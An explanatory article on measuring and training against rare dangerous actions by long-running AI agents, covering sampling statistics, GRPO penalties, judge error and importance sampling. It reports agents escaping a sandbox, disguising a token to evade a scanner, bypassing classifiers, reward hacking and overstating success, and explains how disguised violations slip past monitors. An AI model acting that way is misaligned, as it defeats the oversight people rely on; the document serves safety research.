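# Rare safety-relevant events in long AI agent episodes and how to train on them

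## Rare dangerous actions in long agent episodes

An AI agent is a language model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and set to work on a task with little supervision. Agents write software, run experiments and handle correspondence, and some work for hours or days before a person looks at the result. Most of this work does no harm, but occasionally an agent deletes data it had no permission to touch, passes on a password, or leaves the sandbox, the restricted computer environment its developer placed it in. The damage may be impossible to undo. If such actions happen in only one run out of many thousands, the developer has trouble estimating how often they occur and has hardly any examples for training the agent not to take them.

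Research on such rare events draws on statistics, adversarial testing and the methods companies use to train models. Researchers have tried most of the estimation methods on short text outputs, which take little compute to sample, but few of them on the long episodes with tools that matter in practice.

### Basic terms

An agent works in steps. At each step it takes an action, for instance running a command, and receives an observation, such as the output of the command or an error message. An episode, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete run on one task. In the notation of *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) it is a sequence (a₁, ω₁, …, a_N, ω_N), where each a is an action and each ω the observation that followed it. The number of steps, N, is the horizon. (AI researchers also use "time horizon" for the time a skilled person would need for the same task. That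 quantity is human task time, and it need not track the number of steps.)

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, given everything that has happened so far. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities make up the model's policy, and training changes them. Because tokens are usually picked at random, two runs on the same task can diverge after a few words. A rollout is a single output or episode that a developer generates in this way for testing or training.

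An event is the dangerous or forbidden action, or sequence of actions, whose frequency we want to know. It must be defined exactly enough that every finished episode either contains it or does not. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) writes this definition as a function Φ that equals 1 for an output with the event and 0 for an output without it. One of its examples is whether an agent issued a combination of tool calls that deleted important data. The event probability is the chance that one episode contains the event, which equals the average of Φ over everything the policy might do. In practice, a judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, supplies the value of Φ.

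The simplest way to estimate the event probability is direct sampling, or naive Monte Carlo. The developer runs the unaltered agent on ordinary tasks for n episodes, counts the k episodes in which the judge finds the event, and estimates the probability as k/n. If the true probability is p, the event occurs once every 1/p episodes on average, so collecting one example of a 1-in-10,000 event takes about 10,000 episodes.

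### Single steps and sequences

Some events consist of one step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a report on the company's internal use of an agent built to work for very long periods, describes one. On a machine where every command hung, the agent issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. A reader can see what is wrong from that line of the record alone. The command timed out before it took effect, and OpenAI rated the incident low severity.

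In other events, no single action is unsafe on its own. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each step is part of the job, but together they leak data. The paper uses the term "safety drift" for cases in which every action passes a safety check in its immediate context but the episode as a whole violates a safety rule. A judge that sees one action at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, cannot tell whether an email was sent before or after the agent read a set of passwords.

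Their experiment measured this on a small scale. They ran an agent in a simulated environment on 40 office and programming tasks and collected 357 episodes of 2 to 25 steps. On the 72 episodes held back for testing, a model that judged each step alone caught 52.6% of the violating episodes and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. A monitor that tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read and the most powerful tool it had used caught 94.7% and wrongly flagged 11.8%. The comparison favors the monitor, because the monitor classified actions by the same scheme that had produced the labels. The episodes were also short, and over thousands of steps the parts of a harmful sequence can be much further apart.

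### The failures OpenAI reported in July 2026

OpenAI's report of 20 July 2026 contains two more serious cases. The agent was a general-purpose model that had earlier disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company.

In one case, an agent was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, under which entrants open a public pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the agent searched for a weakness, found one after an hour, and opened the pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

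The other case involved a problem for which other systems had submitted successful but private solutions. The agent tried to retrieve these from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works much like a password. The agent then split the token into disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so that the scanner would not detect it. The agent told the user and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

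OpenAI's existing evaluations had shown neither behaviour, and the report gives several reasons. The company had designed its tests around models with shorter horizons. When earlier models hit a sandbox restriction, they stopped and returned to the user, so the episode ended before anything could go wrong. An evaluation that stopped the new agent after half an hour would also have recorded no problems. Many of the safety controls blocked or asked for approval of single actions, and each step in the token case could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long rollouts, which short tests are unlikely to reveal. Test conditions also never quite match real use. After the failures, OpenAI paused access, retrained the model, added monitoring of whole episodes and then restored limited use.

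This is about as direct as any public evidence on long episodes with tools, but it is a developer's own account of selected cases. OpenAI did not state how many episodes its staff had run, so the failures show that such events occur but can't be used to estimate their probability.

### From a rate per step to a probability per episode

Why a longer horizon should matter is easiest to see with a constant rate. Let q be the chance of the event at any single step, and let the steps be independent. An episode of T steps stays clean only if every step does, which has probability (1 − q)^T. The event probability is the remainder:

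P = 1 − (1 − q)^T

If q is one in a million, P is about 0.01% over 100 steps, or one episode in 10,000, and about 1% over 10,000 steps. As long as qT is small, P is close to qT, so a hundred times the steps means roughly a hundred times the risk. When qT is larger, P grows more slowly than T because an episode with several events still counts only once.

The same arithmetic shows how much a stated rate depends on its unit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in monitored internal use, the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched subordinate agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic puts these cases at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is ordinarily one response from the model, and an agent's episode can contain hundreds of them. *Measuring coding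 agent misalignment in the wild* counted by session instead. It used a model judge to read 8,600 real coding agent sessions and, in the public part of that data, found severe evasion of monitoring or review in 1.9% of sessions and severe overstatement of success in 1.8%. A constant rate of 0.01% per completion would also give about 2% over 200 completions. The two studies looked at different models and behaviours, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows that published rates can differ this much without any difference in conduct.

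Real rates vary, so the formula, which assumes a constant q, is only a reference case. The exact version replaces q at each step with the chance of the event among episodes that have had none so far, and multiplies the resulting factors. Dhodapkar and Pishori found violations in all of their research and communication episodes and 80% of their data-handling episodes, against 4% in system administration and 3% in debugging. The highest figures are probably too high, because the labels depend partly on which tool the agent used and could not account for whether it had removed private data from an email before sending it. Within a task, the risk also varied with what the agent had already done. They stress that every agent in their model eventually commits a violation. This follows from how they built the model, just as P approaches 1 for any constant q above zero when T grows without limit,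 and we can infer little from it about an episode of realistic length.

When the rate of forbidden actions is uneven, the reference case can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Suppose the agent meets a locked resource in one episode out of 1,000, takes the forbidden action ten times in that episode, and never takes it otherwise. If each episode has 10,000 steps, the average is still one forbidden action per million steps, but only 0.1% of episodes contain one, while the formula gives 1%. The sandbox escape shows the opposite error. The agent needed an hour to find the weakness, so a rate measured over the opening minutes would have been zero, and no formula could have predicted the later risk from that measurement.

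### What a clean test record leaves open

Developers often have no events to count. If each of n independent episodes has probability p of containing an event, the probability that the judge finds none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

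For 3,000 clean episodes, the bound is about 0.1%, so the test results are consistent with some 1,000 events in a million deployed episodes. An agent with a true event probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode would pass the same test about 74% of the time and still produce around 100 events in the million. The developer would need three million clean episodes to lower the bound to one in a million.

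Even this bound holds only for episodes like those in the test. Suppose the test episodes ran for 100 steps and the deployed ones run for 10,000. The 3,000 clean tests then cover 300,000 steps, which puts the upper bound near 1 in 100,000 per step if the rate is constant. At that bound, nearly 10% of the deployed episodes would contain the event.

A clean record also means only that the judge noticed nothing. If the judge catches half of all events, the bound doubles to 6/n. Medical studies can miss side effects in the same way, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients were studied, and for how long. According to the Understanding AI newsletter article *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, OpenAI's models had been misbehaving on the company's servers for two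 months before some of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The company did not know for most of that time, so a count of events from those weeks would have been zero.

### Where the rarity comes from

The rule of three also assumes independent draws from the work the agent will do. Running one task 3,000 times and running 3,000 different tasks once each give the same n but different information. Suppose an event appears in one episode out of 10,000. Every task may carry that same small chance because the policy gives a little probability to a bad choice. Or one task in 10,000 may produce the event every time. Or the tasks may all be ordinary, while one machine in 10,000 has a password in a readable file and the agent always uses it. Direct sampling across all deployed work would find the same rate in all three cases, but different changes would make the event more common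 in each.

When a dangerous action is rare because of the agent's own random choices, the tester can keep the task fixed but has to reach unlikely continuations of it, for example by sampling from an altered copy of the agent or by copying promising partial episodes. Yang and colleagues study this problem for events as rare as one in a billion, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) covers harmful answers to a single query with probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Both sets of experiments used text outputs from models, not long episodes with tools.

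Rerunning a fixed prompt doesn't help with unusual tasks, because the tester may have the wrong prompt. The tester has to vary the inputs, either by searching for bad ones or by estimating how risk is spread across them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this for prompts that lead a model to produce extremely long or repetitive answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) removes the model's randomness altogether. The inputs are random, the model always picks its most probable next token, and the event occurs when that token is a particular one. Both papers provide evidence about text rather than agent actions. As Yang and colleagues point out, finding one bad input does not establish how often the failure occurs.

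That work has no real counterpart to unusual environments, because a single reply to a prompt involves almost no environment. An agent works with files, permissions, broken tools and other people's data, and testers have to build or alter such settings to find out what it does in them. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) covers agents and tools, but treats the environment's responses as fixed once the agent has made its tool calls, so its safety score applies to a given environment. Someone has to estimate separately how often deployed agents will meet that kind of environment.

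Actual failures can combine all of these. The pull request incident required a task with conflicting instructions, a sandbox with a hole in it, and an agent that kept looking for an hour. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance, the event would occur in one episode in a million, but a tester who set up the conflict and the hole beforehand would see it in one in 100. Recreating past conditions exactly is hard, though. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents to test its new safeguards, it warned that the agent might not pursue the same misaligned action each time, both because of randomness and because the company could only imperfectly reconstruct the environment.

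## Why ordinary sampling gives little training signal

Rare events make training harder as well as measurement. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the agent attempt many tasks, scores each episode, and adjusts the model so that behaviour from high-scoring episodes becomes more likely. To discourage a dangerous action, the developer can subtract a penalty from the score of every episode that contains it. The penalty helps only if the action occurs in the sampled episodes, the judge recognises it, and the update changes the model's behaviour at the step that caused the harm. Any of these conditions can fail when the events are rare and the episodes are long.

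### Learning from episode rewards

Let R(τ) be the reward for an episode τ, and let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. The developer wants to raise J(θ), the average reward over the episodes that the policy π_θ produces. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is all the information available to the agent at step t, aₜ is the action it takes, and E is the average over episodes. The term ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make aₜ more likely given sₜ. A positive reward therefore makes every action in the episode more likely, and a negative reward makes every action less likely. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates the average from the episodes the developer has sampled.

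These estimates are noisy, so developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the typical reward for the task. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) presents the proof that this does not bias the estimates. The probabilities of all possible actions add to one, so a constant reward has no effect on the policy on average.

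Older methods get the baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward to come. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without one. The agent attempts the same task G times, and the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for the advantage A, which takes the place of R(τ) in the gradient:

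Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The full method also limits how much one update can change the probability of an output and penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy.

When rewards take only two values, the advantages depend only on how many episodes get each value. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) work this out for right and wrong answers in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, and the same algebra holds for episodes with and without an event. If k of the G episodes contain the event, each of those gets an advantage of −√((G − k)/k) and each clean one gets +√(k/(G − k)). If one episode in a group of 16 contains the event, it gets −√15, or about −3.87, and the 15 clean episodes get about +0.26 each. If no episode contains the event, all rewards are equal and every advantage is zero.

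### Batches without an event

If the event probability p is 1 in 10,000 and a training batch has 64 tasks with 16 episodes each, the chance that a task's group of 16 episodes contains at least one event is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%. The batch of 1,024 episodes contains 0.1 events on average, so about nine batches in ten have none. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a measure of the fraction of prompts whose groups show any variation in reward. For the safety penalty alone, that fraction would be 0.16%. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also describes "zero-variance prompts", which contribute nothing to the gradient when training tool-calling agents.

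In a real training run, task success varies within most groups, so the model keeps learning, but only about the task. This makes the lack of a safety signal hard to notice. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss curves and accuracy can look stable when groups with identical rewards have stopped producing useful updates. A developer who adds a safety penalty and sees task success rise has even less reason to suspect that the penalty has had no effect. The task reward may also strengthen habits that lead to the event. The OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox had searched for a weakness for an hour, and that kind of persistence usually helps in ordinary work.

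The 0.16% figure assumes that every episode has the same small risk of the event. If instead one task in 10,000 produces the event every time, only 0.64% of batches include that task. When a batch does include it, all 16 episodes in the group get the same penalty, so their advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing from them. A baseline computed over the whole batch would avoid this failure.

A larger penalty looks like an obvious remedy. Write the reward as task reward minus cΦ, where c is the size of the penalty and Φ, as before, is 1 for an episode with the event. The penalty's part of the policy gradient is then

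−c · E[ Φ(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ] = −c · ∇p

which is the right direction, since it lowers the event probability. But one sampled episode contributes nothing with probability 1 − p, and −c times its own summed gradient with probability p. The mean of this contribution is proportional to cp, and its standard deviation to c√p. After n episodes, the ratio of the signal to the noise is proportional to √(np), and c has cancelled. For a batch of 1,024 episodes that ratio is about 0.32 at best, when all events call for the same change to the parameters. A penalty ten times as large leaves nine batches in ten as empty as before and makes the update from the tenth one ten times as big.

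In GRPO, c cancels even earlier. If the event is the only thing that distinguishes the episodes in a group of 16, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty, and the episode with the event gets an advantage of −3.87 whatever c is. If task rewards vary too, c does matter, but it also affects the other episodes. Suppose that eight of the 16 episodes succeed and earn 1, the rest earn 0, and one of the successes involved the event. With a penalty of 1, that episode gets the same advantage as a failed one, −0.88. With a penalty of 10, it gets −3.79, but the gap in advantage between success and failure among the other 15 episodes shrinks from 2 to about 0.43, so the model learns to avoid the event but learns much less about the task from that group.

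The signal also weakens as training succeeds. The gradient above equals −cp times the average summed gradient of the episodes that contain the event, so it falls in proportion to p. Once p has dropped from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the event appears in about one batch in a hundred. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives that GRPO's gradient is largest when half the group succeeds, where the reward variance p(1 − p) is 0.25. At 1 in 10,000, the variance is 2,500 times smaller. When all rewards in a group are identical, the only remaining gradient comes from the penalty for moving away from the reference model, according to a lemma in *ExTra* (2026). If the reference model dates from before the safety training, this penalty moves the policy back toward the old event rate. Risk-sensitive objectives, which give the worst episodes extra weight, help little when a batch contains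 no bad episodes.

GRPO can reduce dangerous conduct when it is common. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained tool-using models on 2,353 constructed cases, 2,000 of them harmful by design, and sampled eight episodes per case. The reward checked tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%. A model that fails about half the time will produce groups with both safe and unsafe episodes in nearly every batch. The episodes were also limited to four turns, so the result is weak evidence about how well GRPO would work on an event that occurs once in 10,000 episodes of several thousand steps.

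### Errors by the judge

When the event does occur, someone or something has to notice it. Suppose a judge catches 90% of events and wrongly flags 1% of clean episodes. At our rate of 1 in 10,000, a million episodes contain 100 events. The judge flags 90 of them, along with 9,999 clean episodes, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct. A batch of 1,024 episodes contains, on average, about ten false flags and 0.09 true ones. Around 15% of the groups have a flagged episode, and an episode that is the only one flagged in its group gets an advantage of −3.87 whether the judge was right or wrong.

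If the judge's errors are random, the average update still points in the right direction. The flag rate is 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.89p, where p is the event rate, so the errors reduce the average effect of the penalty by only 11%. The larger problem is noise. Flags are about 100 times as common as events, and under the plain policy gradient, the developer would need roughly 130 times as many episodes to get the same signal-to-noise ratio as with an error-free judge.

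Real judges make systematic errors, and the agent learns from them. If a judge tends to flag any episode in which the agent handles a password or changes a file's permissions, training will discourage legitimate administrative work. The surest way to avoid a flag is to do nothing, and Loye and colleagues warn that coarse rewards can encourage excessive refusal. In an extreme case from their comparison, training GLM-4.7-Flash on a guard model's yes-or-no verdicts reduced its score on a benchmark of ordinary function calls from 68.4% to zero. A simple rule-based reward had the same effect on that model. They attribute this to the model's sensitivity to reward design, and did not test whether false flags were to blame.

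A violation that the judge misses goes unpunished if it has no bearing on the task, but if it helps with the task, training makes it more likely. Suppose a violation adds g to the task reward, and the judge catches it with probability d and applies a penalty c. The agent gains g − dc on average, so the penalty deters the violation only if c is greater than g/d. With g = 1 and d = 0.9, a penalty of 1.2 is enough. But d will differ between versions of the same act. Suppose the judge catches 95% of cases in which the agent openly uses a stolen password, but only 5% of those in which it disguises the password first. With g still 1 and a penalty of 5, open use lowers the agent's average reward by 3.75, while disguised use raises it by 0.75. Training would then shift the agent from open to disguised use, and detected violations would fall while the agent kept breaking the rule. Current agents can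 find such versions, as OpenAI's did when it disguised an authentication token.

GRPO can make this worse. If 15 episodes in a group fail at the task and one succeeds through an unnoticed violation, the successful episode, including the violation, gets an advantage of +3.87. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in search agents. An agent that reaches the right answer by a detour or a lucky guess gets the same weight as one that worked it out, because the advantage formula uses only the final reward.

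### How well current judges do

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a test for judges. It has 517 transcripts of coding agents, averaging about 26 utterances each. In 268 of them the agent reward hacks, meaning it games the measure of success, for instance by editing the tests so that they pass. The other 249 are clean. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

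The paper's "Detection Rate" is a macro F1 score, not the percentage of hacks that the judge found. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of hacks caught), and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes. On an evenly divided set, a coin toss would score about 50%. A judge can score low by being too cautious. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms but had extremely poor recall.

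Some of the reasons these judges missed hacks would apply to any judge of agents. They passed a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, because the agent had been open about what it was doing, or because they classified it as poor engineering. They were much better at naming the type of hack when an agent had tampered with tests than when it had leaked information or abused a tool, though leaks and tool abuse are closer to the dangerous actions at issue here. Using several judges doesn't solve false flags. Deshpande and colleagues report that judges unanimously flagged 3.5% of the clean transcripts, which at our base rate would mean about 35,000 false flags for every 100 events. Comparing transcripts helped, but the context windows of several models limited the test to ten transcripts at a time, and a single episode of several thousand steps could fill such a window.

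*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of harms. It has 1,000 synthetic transcripts of tool-using agents, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, and people reviewed all the labels. In some transcripts, a risk that enters early takes effect only several turns later. The judge must classify each transcript as safe or unsafe. The first column below comes from the paper. The false flag rates follow from the paper's precision and recall, and the last column applies both rates to an event probability of 1 in 10,000.

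| Judge | Unsafe transcripts caught | Safe transcripts wrongly flagged | Correct flags at a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 40% | 1 in 4,500 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 73.8% | 23% | 1 in 3,100 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | 18% | 1 in 2,600 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 88.9% | 61% | 1 in 6,800 |

GPT-5.4 has the best F1 score of the judges tested (76.7%), but it would be a worse choice than Gemini-3-Flash for rare events, because nearly all flags come from clean episodes and their number depends on the false flag rate. The last column is too pessimistic about ordinary work. Li and colleagues built safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so many safe transcripts contain a risk that the agent handled correctly, and a judge should find these harder than a routine bug fix. Still, for half of its flags to be right at our base rate, a judge that catches 90% of events could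 wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 clean episodes. A benchmark with 503 safe transcripts can't confirm a rate that low, because even a judge that flagged none of them would have a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% on its false flag rate.

ATBench transcripts average nine turns, and long episodes are probably harder to judge. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how judges deteriorate as a conversation grows to more than 8,000 words. The safety score of a judge that kept a running memory of the conversation fell from about 78% to 55%, and that of a judge with ordinary fine-tuning fell below 50%. Their own detection method, *TRACE* (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name), compresses the whole transcript into 16 vectors, then rereads it with those vectors as a guide. Its score fell only from about 79% to 76%. The test used text conversations, and 8,000 words is short for an agent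 that runs for hours.

Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain the evidence. In a small experiment, *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the agent's transcript and the recorded outcome, but no logs from the machine the agent ran on. The model missed 65% of the reward hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than guessing.

### Measuring what the judge misses

A developer can have people check the flagged episodes before applying any penalty. This removes false flags, and it may be affordable with about ten flags in a batch of 1,024. It doesn't catch events the judge missed, because people review only the flagged episodes.

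To estimate how many events the judge misses, the developer draws m of the U unflagged episodes at random and has a careful reviewer check each one's transcript and system logs. If the reviewer finds j events, the estimated number of misses is U · j/m. For example, if an event occurs in 1% of 100,000 episodes, the same judge as before catches 900 events and misses 100, which are among about 98,000 unflagged episodes. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged episodes would contain about five of the missed events, enough for a rough estimate of the judge's recall.

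For an event that occurs in 1 in 10,000 episodes, the same procedure takes far more reviewing. Out of a million episodes, about 990,000 go unflagged, and ten of those contain the event, so a reviewer would have to read around 99,000 unflagged episodes to find one. If 3,000 random unflagged episodes turn out clean, the upper bound is again 0.1%, or 990 misses. Since the judge caught 90 events, its true recall could be as low as 8%. The developer can get a better estimate from the same effort by reviewing a larger share of the episodes that the judge scored as somewhat suspicious and then correcting for the uneven sampling. This helps with borderline cases but not with violations that the judge scored as not at all suspicious.

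### One penalty for thousands of steps

Even a correct flag on an episode doesn't identify which action was at fault, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. In GRPO, the advantage of an episode multiplies the gradient of every step in it. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the reward comes only at the end, each token gets the same advantage, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in the same way. If an agent issues one forbidden command in an episode of 5,000 steps, the update makes not only that command less likely but also the other 4,999 actions, including reading the instructions, running the tests and asking the user a question.

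Over enough episodes, most of these changes cancel out. An action that is equally common in clean and dangerous episodes becomes more likely after clean ones and less likely after dangerous ones, so its average change is zero. But a developer who sees one event in ten batches has far too few events for the changes to average out. If the gradients of all steps are about equally long and point in unrelated directions, the 4,999 harmless steps together produce a change about 70 times as large as the one harmful step does.

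Penalties on some harmless actions will not cancel out across episodes, because those actions occur mainly in episodes that end badly. OpenAI's agent told the user that it was disguising the token, and penalising the whole episode would have made both the disguise and the disclosure less likely. When the event is a sequence of actions, such as leaking a confidential file by emailing a summary of it, a penalty also discourages the harmless steps of reading and summarising files.

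In Wang and colleagues' objective, longer episodes also weaken the training signal from each token, because the algorithm divides each episode's gradient by the number of tokens in it. A forbidden command of 50 tokens makes up 1% of a 5,000-token episode but only 0.01% of a 500,000-token one, so the same penalty has a hundredth of the effect on the command. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox after a long search would therefore get a weaker correction for that step than one that breaks out at once.

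A judge could in principle identify the harmful step, but there is little evidence so far on how well judges do this. ATBench has no labels for single steps, but it does ask judges to name how an unsafe episode went wrong. GPT-5.4 did so correctly for only 13.5% of the unsafe transcripts. Ambiguity in the categories explains part of this low score, since human annotators agreed with one another in only 67.3% of cases. Even so, recognising that an episode went wrong is evidently much easier than explaining how.

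A good critic would assign nearly the whole loss to the forbidden command, because the expected penalty is close to zero just before that step and c just after it. However, the critic has to learn this from the same few events. Mishra and colleagues argue that GRPO, which has no critic, is suited only to single responses. GRPO estimates the expected reward at the start of an episode and uses that estimate at every later step. They calculate that the resulting error in each step's advantage grows with the number of steps. Their proof about baselines implies that the gradient stays correct on average, so in long episodes the error should mostly add noise. Their experiments used short answers to school mathematics problems, so they don't show how much the error matters in long episodes.

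Rewarding individual steps would reduce this noise. Restarting the agent from a state saved shortly before the harmful action would also reduce it, because the sampled episodes would then share a harmless beginning and differ only in what the agent did next.

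## Importance sampling with an altered copy of the agent

A developer can restart an agent just before a harmful action only if someone has already recorded an episode that leads to that action. For an event that occurs once in 10,000 or once in a billion episodes, the developer may have no such recording. One way to get recordings is to build an altered copy of the agent that takes the harmful action often and run it on the same task. The developer then corrects the count of harmful actions for the alteration. Statisticians call this method importance sampling and the altered copy the proposal.

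The method suits a fixed task where the event is rare because of the agent's own random choices, though the same correction works for an altered distribution of tasks. All the results below are for text (ten to fifty tokens of a story, a single answer to a question, or a short piece of code). None covers an agent that uses tools over several steps.

### The estimator

Let π be the agent's policy and μ the policy of the altered copy, and write π(τ) and μ(τ) for the probabilities that each of them produces the episode τ. The event probability p is the total probability of all episodes with Φ = 1. Multiplying and dividing by μ(τ) doesn't change it:

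p = Σ π(τ) Φ(τ) = Σ μ(τ) · [π(τ)/μ(τ)] · Φ(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over episodes of the altered copy. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight w(τ). The developer runs the copy n times and computes

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(τᵢ) Φ(τᵢ)

Suppose the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode with the unaltered agent and 1 in 5 with the copy. If the copy makes every version of the event 2,000 times as likely, each episode with the event has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. In 500 runs of the copy, the developer sees about 100 events, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability. In 500 runs of the unaltered agent, the expected number of events is 0.05.

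Finding the weight takes little extra work. The original model can compute the probability of the copy's text in one pass, so nobody has to run the task again. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, weighting a rollout added 10% overhead on the small model GPT-2 and 14% on Gemma-2. The same weights can also correct training updates computed from the copy's episodes.

### Weights over a whole episode

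An agent's episode contains its own actions and the environment's responses. If env(ωₜ | sₜ, aₜ) is the chance of the response ωₜ after the action aₜ, the original agent produces the episode with probability

π(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · env(ωₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The formula for the copy has μ(aₜ | sₜ) in place of π(aₜ | sₜ) but the same environment terms, which therefore cancel:

w(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

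If a command times out 3% of the time, the factor 0.03 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance weight and cancels. The developer therefore doesn't need to know it. This matters because nobody could write down the probability of every web page and error message an agent might receive. The cancellation still holds when some information is hidden from the agent, such as the contents of files it has not opened. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives the corresponding formula for conversations, in which the probabilities of the simulated user's replies cancel, but leaves the experiment to future work.

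The environment's response probabilities cancel only if both agents face the same simulator, so that each response has the same probability given the same history and action. A live website that blocks the tester's account after the first few runs would break this condition. The product must also cover everything the altered model writes, including its private reasoning and any summaries of its earlier work. If the model launches subordinate agents that run on the same altered model, the product must cover their choices too.

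Altering the agent also doesn't make a rare environment more common. If only one sandbox in 100 has a hole, the altered copy can escape in at most one run out of 100.

### What makes a good altered agent

The best possible copy would produce only episodes with the event, in the same proportions as the original agent does. Its probabilities would be μ*(τ) = π(τ)Φ(τ)/p. Every episode would then have the weight p, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this copy without already knowing p, but it shows what to aim for. Yang and colleagues split the error of a real copy into two parts:

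Var(p̂)/p² = (1/n) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

Here r is the share of the copy's episodes that contain the event. The chi-square term χ² is zero when the copy makes every route to the event more likely by the same factor, and grows as those factors become more uneven. With r = 1/2 and χ² = 0, the bracket equals 1, and 100 episodes give a standard error of 10% of p, however rare the event is. If p is one in a billion, direct sampling would need about 100 billion episodes for the same precision. But if χ² is 99, the bracket is 199, and the developer needs 19,900 of the copy's episodes for that precision, even though half of them contain the event.

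A common check on the unevenness is the effective sample size, which for a set of weights is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 100 episodes with the event have equal weights, the ESS is 100. If one episode has 1,000 times the weight of each of the other 99, the ESS falls to about 1.2, because that episode determines nearly the whole estimate. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. As the number of episodes with the event grows, their ESS divided by that number approaches 1/(1 + χ²).

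A high ESS can still be misleading, because it depends only on the episodes that were sampled. Suppose an agent can leak a password in two ways, by emailing it openly or by hiding it in a program, and each has a probability of 1 in 20,000. The altered copy emails the password in 20% of its episodes but hides it in only one in a million. In 1,000 runs, the developer will see about 200 emails, all with a weight of 0.00025, and almost certainly no hidden passwords. The ESS looks perfect, but the estimate is 1 in 20,000, half the true value of 1 in 10,000.

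About once in 1,000 such experiments, a hidden password turns up. Its weight is 50, so the estimate jumps to about 5%, which is 500 times too high. The estimator is still correct on average across experiments. But a developer usually runs only one, which will probably give an underestimate with no sign that anything is missing.

The altered agent needs to misbehave in the ways the original would. It may instead announce that it intends to cause harm and then do so, while the original would reach the same event through an ordinary-looking series of commands. Episodes with such an announcement are common under the altered agent but very rare under the original, so their weights are tiny and they contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

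### Steering the model's activations

A language model represents each token it reads or writes as a long list of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, researchers can compare the activations for safe and unsafe examples, derive a direction from the difference, and shift the activations along it while the model runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, from April 2026, uses this method to make an altered copy of the model that produces harmful outputs often enough to count.

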